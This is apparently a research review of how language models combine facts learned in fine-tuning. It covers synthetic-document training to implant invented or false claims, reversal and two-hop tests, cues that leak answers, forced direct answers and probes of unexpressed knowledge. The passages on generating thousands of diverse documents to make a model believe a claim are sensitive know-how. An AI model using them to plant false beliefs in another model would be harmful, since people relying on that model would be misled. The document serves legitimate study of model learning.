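Many researchers now write whole documents instead of rewording single sentences. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim, including academic papers, news articles and textbook passages, all consistent with a description several paragraphs long. Comparing this with fine-tuning on paraphrases of the description, they identified the diversity of the documents as a key reason that models applied the claim to related questions. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses 10,000 documents per fact for its main fine-tuned models. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which five versions were enough, but uses 200 to 300 very short documents per invented entity in each language so that the facts are scattered as they are on the web.

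These datasets are more realistic, but it is harder to keep the tested inferences out of them. The description used to generate Slocum's documents includes potential implications of the claim. One test of the cake claim asks about safety rules in commercial kitchens, which would differ if ovens ran hotter, and a generator working from those implications could easily write about such rules. This is fine if the goal is a model that believes the claim, but a correct answer might then be recall rather than inference. The documents in the cross-lingual study also "state or imply" each fact, so they need the same caution before anyone uses the design to study inference.

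Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, distinguish variety of style from variety of topic. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 700 million tokens of rewritten versions of 265 short stories, and tested it on multiple-choice questions about the plots. The gains from simple rephrasing levelled off as the amount of text grew, as did the gains from every other existing method they tried. In their explanation, rephrased documents differ in style but repeat the same topics, while documents built around pairs of characters or places cover more topics in much the same style. Accuracy kept rising for longer when they combined documents with questions and answers, and it rose faster still when they told the rewriting model to focus each document on a particular question.

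A document written to help answer a question often contains the answer, so this last method suits teaching better than testing. The test also allowed some reasoning in the context window, because the model wrote a short explanation before each answer. Another of their comparisons is more useful for studying inference. Training on the story documents mixed with questions and answers about unrelated medical texts worked better than training on the story documents alone. The medical questions contain nothing about the stories, so they must have taught the model something general, such as how to recall what it has read when asked.

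The format of a rewording may matter more than its phrasing. In a small pretraining test, *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* found that leaving out reformatted text reduced world knowledge scores by 4.6%, while leaving out rephrased text mainly reduced scores on a language understanding test. The researchers suspect that reformatting helps because it gives the facts a structure. *KItCAT* (2026) compares rephrasing with writing documents that describe how the entities in a text are related. On questions about companies, training on rephrased text nine times the size of the original gave a score of 22.35, while training on documents relating entities, at five times the original size, gave 24.53.

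*KItCAT* proposes corrupting the input during training, for example by masking parts of it. With this method, the original text alone scored 26.84, higher than either kind of added text. Masking adds no new sentences, so it cannot put the conclusion or the rewriting model's knowledge into the training data. This makes it attractive for studying inference, although the experiment measured only how well the model learned the facts.

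How paraphrases are divided among training examples also matters. Park and colleagues found that if a training example opened with the news item itself, the model learned almost nothing from the questions and answers that followed. They suggest that the item made the answers easy to predict, which left little error to learn from. Lampinen and colleagues likewise found that augmented data worked better when each sentence was a separate training example. Thirty paraphrases in one document may therefore teach far less than the same paraphrases in thirty documents, and an experimenter who combines them could mistake the result for a failure of reasoning.

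### Controls for paraphrases

The fixed-size test from the chatbot study is a good starting point. For example, every run could use 300 documents per fact, written in 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 distinct wordings, each repeated equally often. The runs should also have the same total number of tokens, because 300 poems contain far more text than 300 short sentences, and should mention each name the same number of times.

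A series of runs with increasing numbers of wordings gives a dose-response curve, a plot of accuracy against the amount of variety. If variety helps, accuracy should rise with the number of wordings and then level off. A sudden jump at one point suggests that a particular paraphrase caused the gain. The experimenter can check this by training on a second, separate set of 30 paraphrases. If the two sets' scores differ by much more than the scores of two runs on the same set, both sets are worth reading closely.

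Experiments on reversal also need paraphrases that preserve order. A natural rewording of "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" is "'A Journey Through Time' was directed by Daphne Barrington", which reverses the fact. A program can reject such paraphrases by comparing the positions of the name and the title, but it has to check every mention. For example, "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time', and critics praised Barrington for it" starts in the right order but repeats her surname after the title. Running the experiment once with order-preserving paraphrases and once with unrestricted ones shows how much the reversed sentences contribute.

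A paraphrase should also not state the conclusion, and how to check this depends on the inference. For a two-hop question, the experimenter can give a capable model one training document at a time and ask it the test question. No single document should be enough to answer it. This check doesn't work for reversal, because the original sentence is enough to answer the question, so the experimenter has to rely on the order check instead. In the chatbot experiments, the equivalent is to search the documents for sample outputs.

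### A paraphrase that leaks

Suppose an experimenter wants 30 paraphrases of "Russ is married to Hay" and gives the rewriting model the whole table of invented people so that it gets the names right. One of the results is "Russ and his Showing-born wife, Hay, are married". The added birthplace is true in the invented world, so a reader skimming the list for errors would probably accept the sentence.

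The sentence makes it easy for the model to associate "Russ" directly with "Showing", because Hay's name comes only after both, and ten epochs give it ten chances to do so. The usual recall checks don't reveal this association, because the model can also recall who Russ married and where Hay was born.

The experimenter could have prevented this by showing the rewriting model one fact at a time, since the model could then mention Hay's birthplace only by luck. A search for documents that contain both "Russ" and "Showing" would also find the sentence. If the experiment has already run, the experimenter can remove every such sentence and retrain from the same starting model. If accuracy falls for the couples whose paraphrases leaked and stays about the same for the others, the leak was responsible.

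Reading the documents is a reasonable check for a few thousand short sentences, but not for 10,000 documents per fact. If one document in a thousand leaks, the full set contains about ten leaks, but a random sample of 300 has only about a 26% chance of including one. The search for names and the question-answering check should therefore cover every document.

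## How can the test question or the model's own output give the answer away?

Even when no training document states the conclusion, a model can pick up cues to it from the wording of the question, the layout of the prompt, the worked examples before the question, or the words it writes before its answer.

A table in the chatbot study by Berglund and colleagues compares three ways a model can arrive at a German reply, which are following an instruction, repeating a memorised example, and connecting two training documents. Only the third, which is out-of-context reasoning, requires the model to use a document that says Pangolin answers in German, and the prompt shares no keywords with that document. The model's output is identical in all three cases, so an experimenter can't tell from a score which one a test involves.

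### Words shared with a training document

Suppose the documents say that Hay was born in Showing, a harbour city, and no other city in the dataset has a harbour. If the test question is "In which harbour city was Russ's spouse born?", the model can answer "Showing" from the word "harbour", without using any facts about Russ or Hay.

Some overlap between the question and the training documents is unavoidable. The question has to name Russ, so it shares a word with the document about his marriage. Overlap is a problem when the question shares words with the document that contains the answer. In the main chatbot experiment, the prompt and the sentences about answering in German both named Pangolin. The model still had to turn a description into behaviour, but it could find the right description from the name alone.

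Berglund's team removed this overlap in Experiment 1c, where the prompt identified the chatbot only by an alias. Pangolin's aliases referred to its maker, Latent, and its 64k context window. The researchers added training documents that linked each alias to a chatbot's name but never mentioned the chatbot's task. At test time, they asked how "the AI assistant with a 64k context window" would reply. To answer correctly, the model had to connect the alias to Pangolin, and Pangolin to replying in German.

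The best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9% averaged over the seven chatbots. Most of that came from the German task, and scores on most of the other tasks were close to zero. The researchers still claim out-of-context reasoning because, with one prompt format, the GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the test questions. They say that nothing else can explain this.

The argument is reasonable, since an English question does little to prompt a reply in German. But the training set contained hundreds of sentences about German, and the auxiliary demonstrations included a chatbot that replies in French, so fine-tuning might have made the models more likely to switch languages regardless of the prompt. Counting how often the same models reply in German to the aliases of the other six chatbots would test this. If they rarely do, the claim holds, though only for one task and for the GPT-3 models,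 which date from 2020.

### A test template that copies a training template

Suppose the training set includes demonstrations of an extra chatbot, Heron, which replies in German, and each one begins "You are Heron, responding to a user". If the test prompt begins "You are Pangolin, responding to a user", the model may reply in German only because the prompt has the same format, not because of the description of Pangolin.

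The demonstrations in the chatbot study opened with a line like this, so Berglund and colleagues ran most of their tests in a plainer format that never occurred in training. When they tested the largest GPT-3 in the training format, it scored 42%, against 37% in the plain one. But the training format also prompts the model to write out its thinking, so the higher score could come from either the familiar format or the written reasoning. Curie, a smaller model, did worse in the training format (20% against 29%).

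Their reinforcement learning experiment gives some evidence that behaviour can spread between names that appear in the same prompt layout. They rewarded German replies only in prompts that named Pangolin. Afterwards the model also replied in German more often as Barracuda and Narwhal, although this increase was at least ten times smaller than the one for Pangolin.

Reusing the wording of training questions can also inflate scores on the recall check. Balesni and colleagues tested one-hop facts with the same questions that the models had seen in training, so a perfect score could partly reflect memorised strings. Their chain-of-thought scores are better evidence that the models knew the facts, because the models had to retrieve both facts to answer a question they had not seen.

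### Worked examples in the prompt

Lizard is the invented chatbot that names the month a holiday falls in. If the prompt begins with an example of Lizard answering "December" to "Christmas", any competent model will answer "October" to "Halloween", even if it has never read a description of Lizard.

Worked examples can also give away part of the answer, such as its type. Suppose each invented person has a home city, an employer and a pet, with 200 possible names of each kind. If three examples all end in a city, a model that is guessing can choose among 200 names instead of 600, which triples its expected score. The experimenter should then calculate chance level from the 200 cities. Balesni's group put 20 examples from the training set before every question. Any hints from these examples don't undermine the conclusion about pairs of invented facts, because the models still scored at chance.

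Examples in the prompt don't always help. Berglund and colleagues began the prompt with an example of another chatbot acting on its description, to hint that the model should do the same. GPT-3's accuracy fell from 34% to 8% in one prompt format and from 19% to 5% in another. The model may have imitated the example's task instead of recalling the one it had been taught, but the researchers did not investigate this.

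### What counts as a direct answer?

When Aardvark, the calling-code chatbot, is given "Australia", the model might reply "Aardvark gives calling codes, so I must answer +61", which is clearly a chain of thought. A bare "+61" is a direct answer, but "The calling code is +61" is harder to classify.

Fine-tuning has taught the model that "calling code" tends to follow "Aardvark", so writing those words may only require recall. Once they are in the context window next to "Australia", the model can finish the sentence from what it learned in pretraining, without having to get from the name Aardvark to the number +61 in one forward pass. On a strict reading of Evans's definition, this reply doesn't count as out-of-context reasoning, because the model has written down the step that identifies the task.

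Berglund and colleagues scored a reply as correct if the right code appeared anywhere in it. They knew that written reasoning could be a problem, so they read ten replies per chatbot to check whether the model recited its description before answering, and found no cases. But if a quarter of one chatbot's replies had contained a recitation, a sample of ten would have contained none about 6% of the time. They may also have read "The calling code is +61" as an ordinary answer rather than a recitation.

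The small 2023 follow-up counted such replies as written reasoning and accepted only "+61". Accuracy fell from 34% to 17%. The experimenter then started the prompt with worked examples of direct answers, such as one in which Raccoon is given "on" and replies "Off", and accuracy returned to about its earlier level. He concluded that the model could plausibly do the task without writing anything first, and that the earlier prompt had not made clear which format he wanted. He was less sure that this would hold for harder reasoning.

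An example about antonyms contains nothing about calling codes, so it cannot teach the model what Aardvark does. This supports the experimenter's reading that the examples only fixed the format. However, his sample prompt shows Raccoon and Quokka, two of the seven original chatbots. If he used the same prompt when testing those two, it gave their tasks away. This probably can't account for the whole recovery. Quokka's task is to repeat a stock phrase, which the stricter rule should hardly affect. Even if Raccoon had gone from zero to 100%, the average over the seven chatbots would have risen by only 14 points, and it rose by about 17.

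A weaker cue is harder to rule out. The examples show that each chatbot turns its input into something short. Without the examples, a model that only half remembers Aardvark might write a sentence about Australia. With them, it might consider a few short replies, such as "Canberra" and "+61". The experimenter could test this by keeping the examples but changing the name to one that never appeared in training. If the model still answers "+61" far more often than an untrained model does, the examples or the fine-tuning have made calling codes a likely guess for any chatbot. If it doesn't, the correct answers for Aardvark depend on its description.

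A model can also fail strict scoring out of habit rather than inability. In the follow-up, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a strong tendency to explain itself and scored only about 13% under the strict rule. Reporting the strict and lenient scores side by side, with and without examples, shows how much of the result depends on the format.

### Models that think before they answer

Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought before each answer, and the company running the model may hide it from users. If it is hidden, an outsider who sees a correct two-hop answer cannot tell whether the model wrote down the bridge entity. Balesni and colleagues left such models, including OpenAI's o-series, out of their comparison on real facts because the chain of thought cannot always be suppressed.

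A model told to answer directly may still reason first, so studies from 2026 mostly enforce direct answers by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply and letting it continue. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) switched reasoning off through the service that ran the models and prefilled "Answer:". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) prefilled an empty thinking block, so that the model continued as if it had already finished thinking.

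*Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses the tightest restriction on output. It opens an answer field for DeepSeek-R1 and lets the model produce only one token, a choice among four letters, so the model has no room to write a reasoning step. This works only when the answer fits in one token, and the list of options is itself a cue. Balesni's team used a looser restriction on open-weight models, allowing only tokens that belonged to valid answers. They also checked that no correct reply contained the bridge entity.

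An experimenter using a company's closed model has to trust that the setting for turning reasoning off works, and an unnoticed failure could greatly distort the results. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) compares the performance of 90 models with reasoning on and off. Some could handle 10 to 15 items with reasoning off and 70 to 85 with it on. If the "off" setting had left reasoning on, those models would have seemed far better at working without writing than they are. Scores with reasoning on can mislead too, because sixteen of the models used up their 8,192 tokens before they reached their limit on the task. Before taking a low chain-of-thought score as a sign that a model doesn't know the facts, an experimenter should check that it had enough tokens to finish.

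Forcing an answer can also make a model appear to lack an ability it has. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the forced answer agreed with the model's most common free answer on 67% of the test questions. On the rest, the model may have needed its reasoning, or it may have handled an unfamiliar reply format badly. Testing one-hop questions in the same forced format helps to distinguish these explanations. A model that cannot name Hay's birthplace when forced to answer at once will not answer the two-hop question correctly either.

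Filler text can change a model's direct answer. Baherwani and colleagues placed filler, such as a count or a list of animals, between the question and the answer, and used the same filler for every question. Across 13 models and three tasks, accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points. The effect depended on seemingly irrelevant details. On multiplication, random numbers and the digits of pi made Qwen3-235B worse when the prompt had no worked examples and better when it had ten. A newer model, Qwen3.5-397B, got about 90% of the multiplications right without filler and almost none after lists of words such as fruits or colours. In those cases it wrote long replies instead of following the short answer format.

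These tasks involve arithmetic and counting variables in code, so they do not show how filler affects the recall of stored facts. Greenblatt found that a meaningless count improved performance on real two-hop questions, which suggests that filler can help there too. The words "The calling code is" might therefore help a model partly by adding tokens before the number, regardless of their meaning. An experimenter can test this by prefilling the same number of neutral tokens instead and seeing how much of the benefit remains. In any case, every condition should have the same number of tokens between question and answer.

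### A procedure for checking a test set

Counting overlaps needs no training run, so it is a sensible place to start. For each word in a test question, the experimenter counts the training documents that contain it, and how many of those also contain the correct answer. Suppose there are 200 couples and 30 documents for each fact. The harbour question would give these counts:

| Word in the question | Documents containing it | Of those, documents containing "Showing" |
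|---|---|---|
| Russ | 30 | 0 |
| born | 6,000 | 30 |
| city | 6,000 | 30 |
| harbour | 30 | 30 |

The counts for "born" and "city" are harmless, because only one in 200 of those documents mentions Showing, the same rate as for any other city. "Harbour" always occurs with the answer, so it has to be removed. The count for "Russ" is zero, so no document links him directly to Showing. The same script can find copied templates by looking for the longest run of words that a test question shares with any training document.

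Counting words misses synonyms. A question about a "port" would pass, although a model that has read about the harbour could easily make the connection. The experimenter should therefore also run the test with its key term removed. Balesni's group did this for questions about real facts, such as who founded the record label of The Centurians. They left out either the starting entity or the first of the two relations, and excluded the questions that models could still answer. With invented facts it is simpler to keep every question and report accuracy on the shortened versions as a baseline. Accuracy on "In which port city was the spouse born?" should be at chance. If the model answers "Showing" much more often than chance, the rest of the question reveals the answer.

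Stripping can miss a cue that works only when the question looks complete. The standard baseline catches such cues by swapping Russ for another husband. If the model still answers "Showing", it is responding to the wording.

To measure how much a score depends on the training format, the experimenter keeps some question templates out of training and compares the model's accuracy on these held-out templates with its accuracy on the training ones. If accuracy is 60% on the training templates and 5% on the held-out ones, the model has mostly learned to complete familiar sentences. But when the 2023 follow-up added its test formats to the training data, accuracy unexpectedly fell from 40% to 32%, which is some reason to think that copied templates were not inflating the chatbot scores.

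After the run, a program should check every reply, since a sample of ten is too small. It can flag any reply that contains the bridge entity, the name of the task, or any words besides the answer. If the service reports the number of reasoning tokens used, any number above zero disqualifies the reply.

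## How should partial learning of a fact be measured?

A model that answers a test question wrongly may still have learned something. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on the statement that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", then ask who directed it. Fine-tuning raises the probability of her name from 0.001 to 0.02, but a famous director's name has a probability of 0.3, so the model still answers with that name.

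Researchers usually take natural logarithms of these probabilities, and the unit is then the nat. A gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72. In the example the probability grows twentyfold, and since the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, the log-probability rises by 3.0 nats. The other measures change by very different amounts:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct name | 0.001 | 0.02 |
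| Log-probability | −6.9 | −3.9 |
| Exact match at temperature zero | 0% | 0% |
| Chance of at least one correct reply in 10 samples | 1% | 18% |
| Chance of at least one correct reply in 100 samples | 10% | 87% |

### Exact match and repeated sampling

Exact match at temperature zero depends only on the model's most probable answer. The probability of Barrington's name could rise to 0.29 without changing the score, and a slight further increase would then turn a failure into a success. Accuracy can therefore stay flat through most of the learning and jump at the end.

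Exact match also marks correct answers wrong when they are worded differently. Berglund and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-3 on a larger version of their dataset, with 100 facts in 100 wordings each. On questions in the trained order, the model scored 99.9% when the answer was a name and 9.8% when it was a description. They suggest that the varied wordings made an exact match less likely. This is plausible, but a model that had not learned the descriptions would get a similar score. Exact match also credits lucky guesses, so the score has to be compared with chance.

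At temperature zero, a model doesn't always give its most probable answer, because it chooses one token at a time. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers per question from three models with seven to nine billion weights. Picking the sampled answer with the highest total probability gave 22.3% accuracy, against 21.2% for the temperature-zero answer.

The share of correct replies among many samples directly estimates the probability of a correct reply. This works on closed models that don't report probabilities, but it takes a lot of samples. At a probability of 0.02, a thousand samples contain about 20 correct replies, give or take four or five.

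If a question counts as passed when any of several replies is right, a model can pass by guessing. A model that picks at random among 20 names has a 40% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Berglund and colleagues used this rule when they asked GPT-4 ten times for the child of each celebrity's parent, and it scored 33%. They used it because a parent may have several children, and a reply naming a sibling isn't wrong. But the rule makes the score hard to compare with one from a single reply.

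### Multiple choice

A multiple-choice question only requires the model to recognise the answer, so it can reveal learning that is too weak for the model to produce the answer unaided. But a model can also answer correctly by eliminating bad options, as happened with the FictionalQA questions about events the model had never read about.

Multiple-choice options can also make the inference easier. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. The models had more trouble answering questions that reversed the order of the source text, but they were no worse at recognising the answers among four options. One explanation is that the options let the model use the order it learned. If "Daphne Barrington" is on the list, the model can recall what Barrington directed and compare it with the question, without having to produce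 her name when given the film. A good score would then show that the model stored the original fact, which the one-hop check already tests.

Multiple choice can miss knowledge too, because the model has to connect its answer to a label. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models whether a conclusion followed from some premises. When the labels were YES and NO, Qwen3-4B preferred YES more strongly for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one in 98% of pairs. When the labels were the letters B and A, this fell to 3% with one ordering of the options. The model could still tell valid conclusions from invalid ones almost perfectly, but it attached them to the wrong letters.

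### Log-probability and the reversal curse

A rise in the correct answer's log-probability can be misleading unless it is compared with the log-probabilities of the other names in the training set. If the training set contains 50 invented names, a model that has learned only the list gives each one a probability of about 0.02. Barrington's gain of 3 nats would then be no evidence that the model had learned who directed the film. If the other names instead averaged 0.002, her name would have an advantage of 2.3 nats over them, which learning the list can't explain.

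Berglund and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of correct and random names to see whether models with near-zero accuracy on reversed facts had still partly learned them. They used the 30 facts that the models had seen only with the name first. For each fact, they gave the model ten held-out prompts containing the description and averaged the log-probability of the correct name. They did the same for a random wrong name, which gave each model 30 averages for correct names and 30 for random ones. They tested 12 models, from four sizes of GPT-3 with three seeds each.

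They ran two statistical tests on each model. The paired t-test compares the average difference between correct and random names with the scatter of those differences. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two whole distributions, so it can also detect a difference in shape. Both give a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large if there were no real one. None of the 24 p-values was below 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance.

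| GPT-3 size (weights) | Correct minus random name, three seeds (nats) | Lowest t-test p-value | Lowest Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −0.15, −0.43, −0.97 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 1.3 billion | −0.99, −0.28, −0.45 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 6.7 billion | −0.80, −0.56, −0.94 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 175 billion | −0.19, −0.70, +0.28 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The difference in log-probability between correct and random names is more informative than the log-probabilities themselves. The three largest models differed only in their seed, yet the average log-probability of the correct names was about −10.5 and −10.9 in two of them and −19.5 in the third. In that third model, the random names were just as improbable as the correct ones.

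### What the null result supports

The lack of a significant difference is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. The averages and p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 nats in 11 of the models and about 1.6 in the other. With errors of that size, a t-test on one model would detect a doubling of the correct name's probability (0.7 nats) only about one time in five. It would almost certainly detect an advantage of 3 nats, except in the noisiest model. For the one model with a positive difference, the 95% confidence interval includes even a fourfold advantage.

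Averaging over ten prompts can also hide an effect. Suppose the model learned to reverse a fact on only one of the prompts, where the log-probability rose from −10.5 to −2, a probability of about 0.14. The average over all ten would rise by only 0.85 nats.

The correct name scored lower than the random one in 11 of the 12 models. If the models were independent and either name were equally likely to score lower, the correct name would score lower in at least 11 of them about 0.3% of the time. But all of them learned the same 30 facts. If the correct names happened to be longer or less natural than the random names, most models would show the same deficit, and training more seeds would only repeat it.

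The choice of random names may also have created the deficit. They came from the fine-tuning set, which included people whose names appeared after a description. Lampinen's group later found that a model is more likely to produce such names when it has to name someone after a description. Any such names among the random ones had an unfair advantage, which could have hidden a small gain for the correct names. An experimenter can avoid this by drawing the wrong names from the same 30 facts, so that each name serves once as the right answer and once as a wrong one.

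Adding facts would help more than adding seeds. If the scatter stayed the same, a test would need about 160 facts to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The analysis should also treat the fact as the unit. Villuri and colleagues did something similar with a cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of the data. They drew whole groups of related questions because the questions within a group are correlated. For the reversal data, this would mean drawing facts and keeping all 12 results for each fact together.

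Despite these weaknesses, the test gives stronger evidence for the reversal curse than accuracy alone. If models were partly learning the reversed facts, the correct names should usually have scored higher than the incorrect ones, and the gap should probably have grown with model size, but neither happened.

### Loss on shuffled answers

Balesni and colleagues compared the loss on correct answers with the loss on shuffled ones and called the gap the loss advantage. The same cities appeared in both sets, so a city that the model found generally likely or unlikely affected both losses equally. When the two facts were in separate documents, the two losses were nearly identical throughout training for both Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The team did not report this comparison for the GPT-4o models, because it requires computing the loss on arbitrary answers.

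In a variant of their experiment, loss detected learning that accuracy missed. They put both facts about a couple in one document but separated them with facts about other couples. With three other couples in between, Llama 3 8B still answered some two-hop questions correctly without a chain of thought. With ten, its accuracy fell to chance, but its loss on the correct answers stayed below its loss on shuffled ones. The researchers take this to mean that it had learned some two-hop reasoning. The lower loss could also come from a weak direct association between Russ and Showing.

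Comparing a model's loss on the correct answers with its loss on shuffled answers is better than comparing it with a fixed chance level. Suppose there are 200 cities, and on every question the model gives one city a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly. It picks the right city on one question in five, far above chance. But its loss is 7.6 nats on every question it gets wrong, so its average loss is 6.1, which is worse than the 5.3 of a model that gives every city 1/200. Comparing 6.1 with 5.3 would suggest that the model had learned nothing. Its loss on shuffled answers is about 7.6, which is 1.5 nats worse than its loss on the correct ones.

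The method can also overstate what a model has learned. If a test set mixes questions about birth cities with questions about birth years, shuffling the answers will pair some city questions with years. The model will assign these answers very low probability, which produces a loss advantage even if it has learned only that a city isn't a number. The experimenter can prevent this by shuffling answers only among questions of the same type.

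Berglund and colleagues used a version that keeps the answer fixed and varies the question. They trained Llama-7B on 30 wordings of the fact about Daphne Barrington by prompt tuning, which adjusts a few vectors placed before the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They then measured the loss on her name after ten descriptions of her and after ten descriptions of other people. Averaged over ten seeds, the two losses were very similar. But the experiment used only one fact, so it adds little to the results from the 30 facts.

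### Knowledge that a model holds but does not produce

Log-probability can understate what a model has learned. Gekhman and colleagues propose a measure, K, that can use either the model's output or its internal calculations. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect answers and score each one. K is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If K is 1, every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, which they call perfect knowledge.

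They compute K with several scoring methods. The external methods use only the model's output probabilities. One takes the probability of the answer, another adjusts that probability for the answer's length, and a third asks the model whether the answer is correct and takes the probability of "True". The internal method uses a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes before producing its output). They train the probe on questions about other facts. If the internal K is reliably higher than every external K, they say that the model has hidden knowledge.

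One of the paper's examples asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Two correct and four incorrect answers made eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, so K, the fraction ranked correctly, was 0.375. Asking the model to verify each answer gave a K of 0.625. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, for a K of 1, although the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples.

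Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best external K. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7% to 9% of questions, depending on the definition, the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect one even though none of the 1,000 samples was correct. The researchers didn't test models with more than nine billion parameters because the method is expensive.

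Villuri and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is visible in the output probabilities. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, answered YES to all 1,200 questions about valid and invalid conclusions, so it scored 50%. But it gave YES a higher probability relative to NO for the valid conclusion than for the invalid one in 89% of pairs, and moving the cutoff between YES and NO raised its accuracy to 81%. A probe ranked the valid conclusion higher in 96% of pairs, but its advantage over the output probabilities almost disappeared in a model with eight billion weights.

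This is a strong objection to studies that compare a probe with the model's answers. It is weaker against *Inside-Out*, which included output probabilities. K in that paper depends on how answers to the same question rank against each other, and a general tendency to say "True" can't change that ranking. The tasks also differ, because Villuri's models judged premises in the prompt, while Gekhman's recalled facts from training.

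Perhaps more importantly, Villuri also found that when models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness about as well as a probe did. A probe can therefore predict correctness without detecting any knowledge in the model. Randomly paired single-token answers remove these cues.

A probe may also do better than guessing on questions the model can't answer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) uses a model's internal states to identify which of several candidate answers the model recognises. Across eight models, the method recovered the answer 70% to 87% of the time when the model knew it and 28% to 40% of the time when it didn't, compared with 25% by chance. A probe's score on unlearned facts is therefore a better baseline than chance.

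Calderon and colleagues look for unexpressed knowledge without examining the model's internals. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually supplies it when given the original text up to the point where the answer appears. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without writing out any reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them across different wordings and in both orders. An experimenter who invents facts can copy this test exactly because they have the training documents. The test can't measure whether a model has made an inference, because no training document contains the conclusion.

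Any method that shows the model a candidate answer has the same problem as multiple choice when testing reversal. A probe that uses the text "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'? Daphne Barrington" may detect the fact in the order the model learned it rather than in reverse.

### When does a small rise count as knowledge?

The model in the opening example fails exact match on who directed the film. It would also fail Calderon's test, which requires more than half of the sampled answers to be correct. But its score on Gekhman's measure, K, would be nearly perfect if the famous director were the only wrong candidate ranked above Barrington. With 30 wrong candidates, K would be 29/30.

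The right standard depends on the claim. A small but reliable rise in the probability of the correct answer refutes the claim that a model doesn't learn the reverse of a fact at all, even if no model ever gives that answer, so Berglund and colleagues had to report likelihoods as well as accuracy. But a probability of 0.02 isn't enough to show that a model can reverse facts, because someone who asks the model will almost always get the wrong name.

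Small probabilities also matter more when a model gets many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.02 chance of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer in 50 independent attempts is 64%. This matters when testing whether a model could ever reveal a dangerous fact, but much less when relying on a single answer.

A small rise in the probability of the correct answer should count as partial knowledge only if it exceeds the rise for wrong answers of the same type in the same model, across many facts and in wordings absent from training. The advantage should also hold under a new random pairing, and even then it may come from a leaked document instead of inference. If it grows steadily with training or model size, it may be an early sign of an ability that will only later appear in accuracy.

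## Which comparison runs does a claim need?

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers 30% of two-hop questions about invented couples correctly without writing any reasoning. Interpreting that score requires knowing what a model would score without combining the facts, and what it could score by combining them perfectly. Comparison runs provide both scores, and testing each rival explanation requires a different run.

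| Rival explanation | Comparison | Extra fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| The model could already answer or guess | Ask the untrained model | No |
| Fine-tuning taught the format and the kind of answer | Train a model on everything except the relevant facts | Yes |
| Training made "Showing" a common answer | Train a model on the same names in shuffled pairs | Yes |
| The model can't do this inference at all | Put both facts in the prompt | No |
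| The model can combine facts only in writing | Allow a chain of thought | No |
| The model never learned one of the facts | Ask for each fact separately | No |

Recall and the facts-in-prompt test together set a ceiling on the score. If the model recalls 80% of the marriages and 70% of the birthplaces, it knows both facts for about 56% of couples, assuming the two kinds of failure are unrelated. If it also answers 95% of the questions when both facts are in its prompt, the ceiling is about 53%, and a score of 30% is more than half of that. If it answers only 35% with the facts in its prompt, the ceiling falls to about 20%, and a score of 30% suggests that the model is using a shortcut.

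Berglund and colleagues ran the facts-in-prompt test on their chatbot tasks by putting a description such as "Answer the question in German" in the prompt. They put some worked examples from unrelated tasks before the description because their models had not been trained to follow instructions. Every model did better with the description in the prompt than from memory, but the smaller models still did worse than the larger ones. Some of the improvement with size in the chatbot experiments therefore comes from larger models being better at antonyms or German, not at out-of-context reasoning. The researchers could not say how much, because the ratio between the two scores varied from model to model.

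### When training makes an answer common

Training can make a phrase more likely after any question because the training text contains it so often. In the chatbot tests, the smallest GPT-3 averaged 10% after training, compared with 2% for the largest GPT-3 before training. But nearly all of the 10% came from Quokka, whose stock phrase the model gave 60% of the time. It scored about 10% on sentiment and zero on the other five tasks. A model that gave Quokka's phrase in reply to 60% of all inputs, whichever chatbot the prompt named, would score about as well. Counting the phrase in the model's replies as the other chatbots would show whether it did this. The largest GPT-3 can't have had this habit to the same degree after training, since it mostly gave correct antonyms as Raccoon.

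In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) suggest why such changes can spread to unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. One of their tasks taught the model to make cautious or risky choices. The addition's contributions on a training example and on a passage about the battle of Trafalgar lay almost along a single line. In effect, fine-tuning had added a nearly constant vector to the model's internal calculations, which pushed it towards a general concept whatever the text was about. In another task, they found that adding a fixed vector can still produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. Experimenters therefore need to ask unrelated questions to find out whether a change is general or specific.

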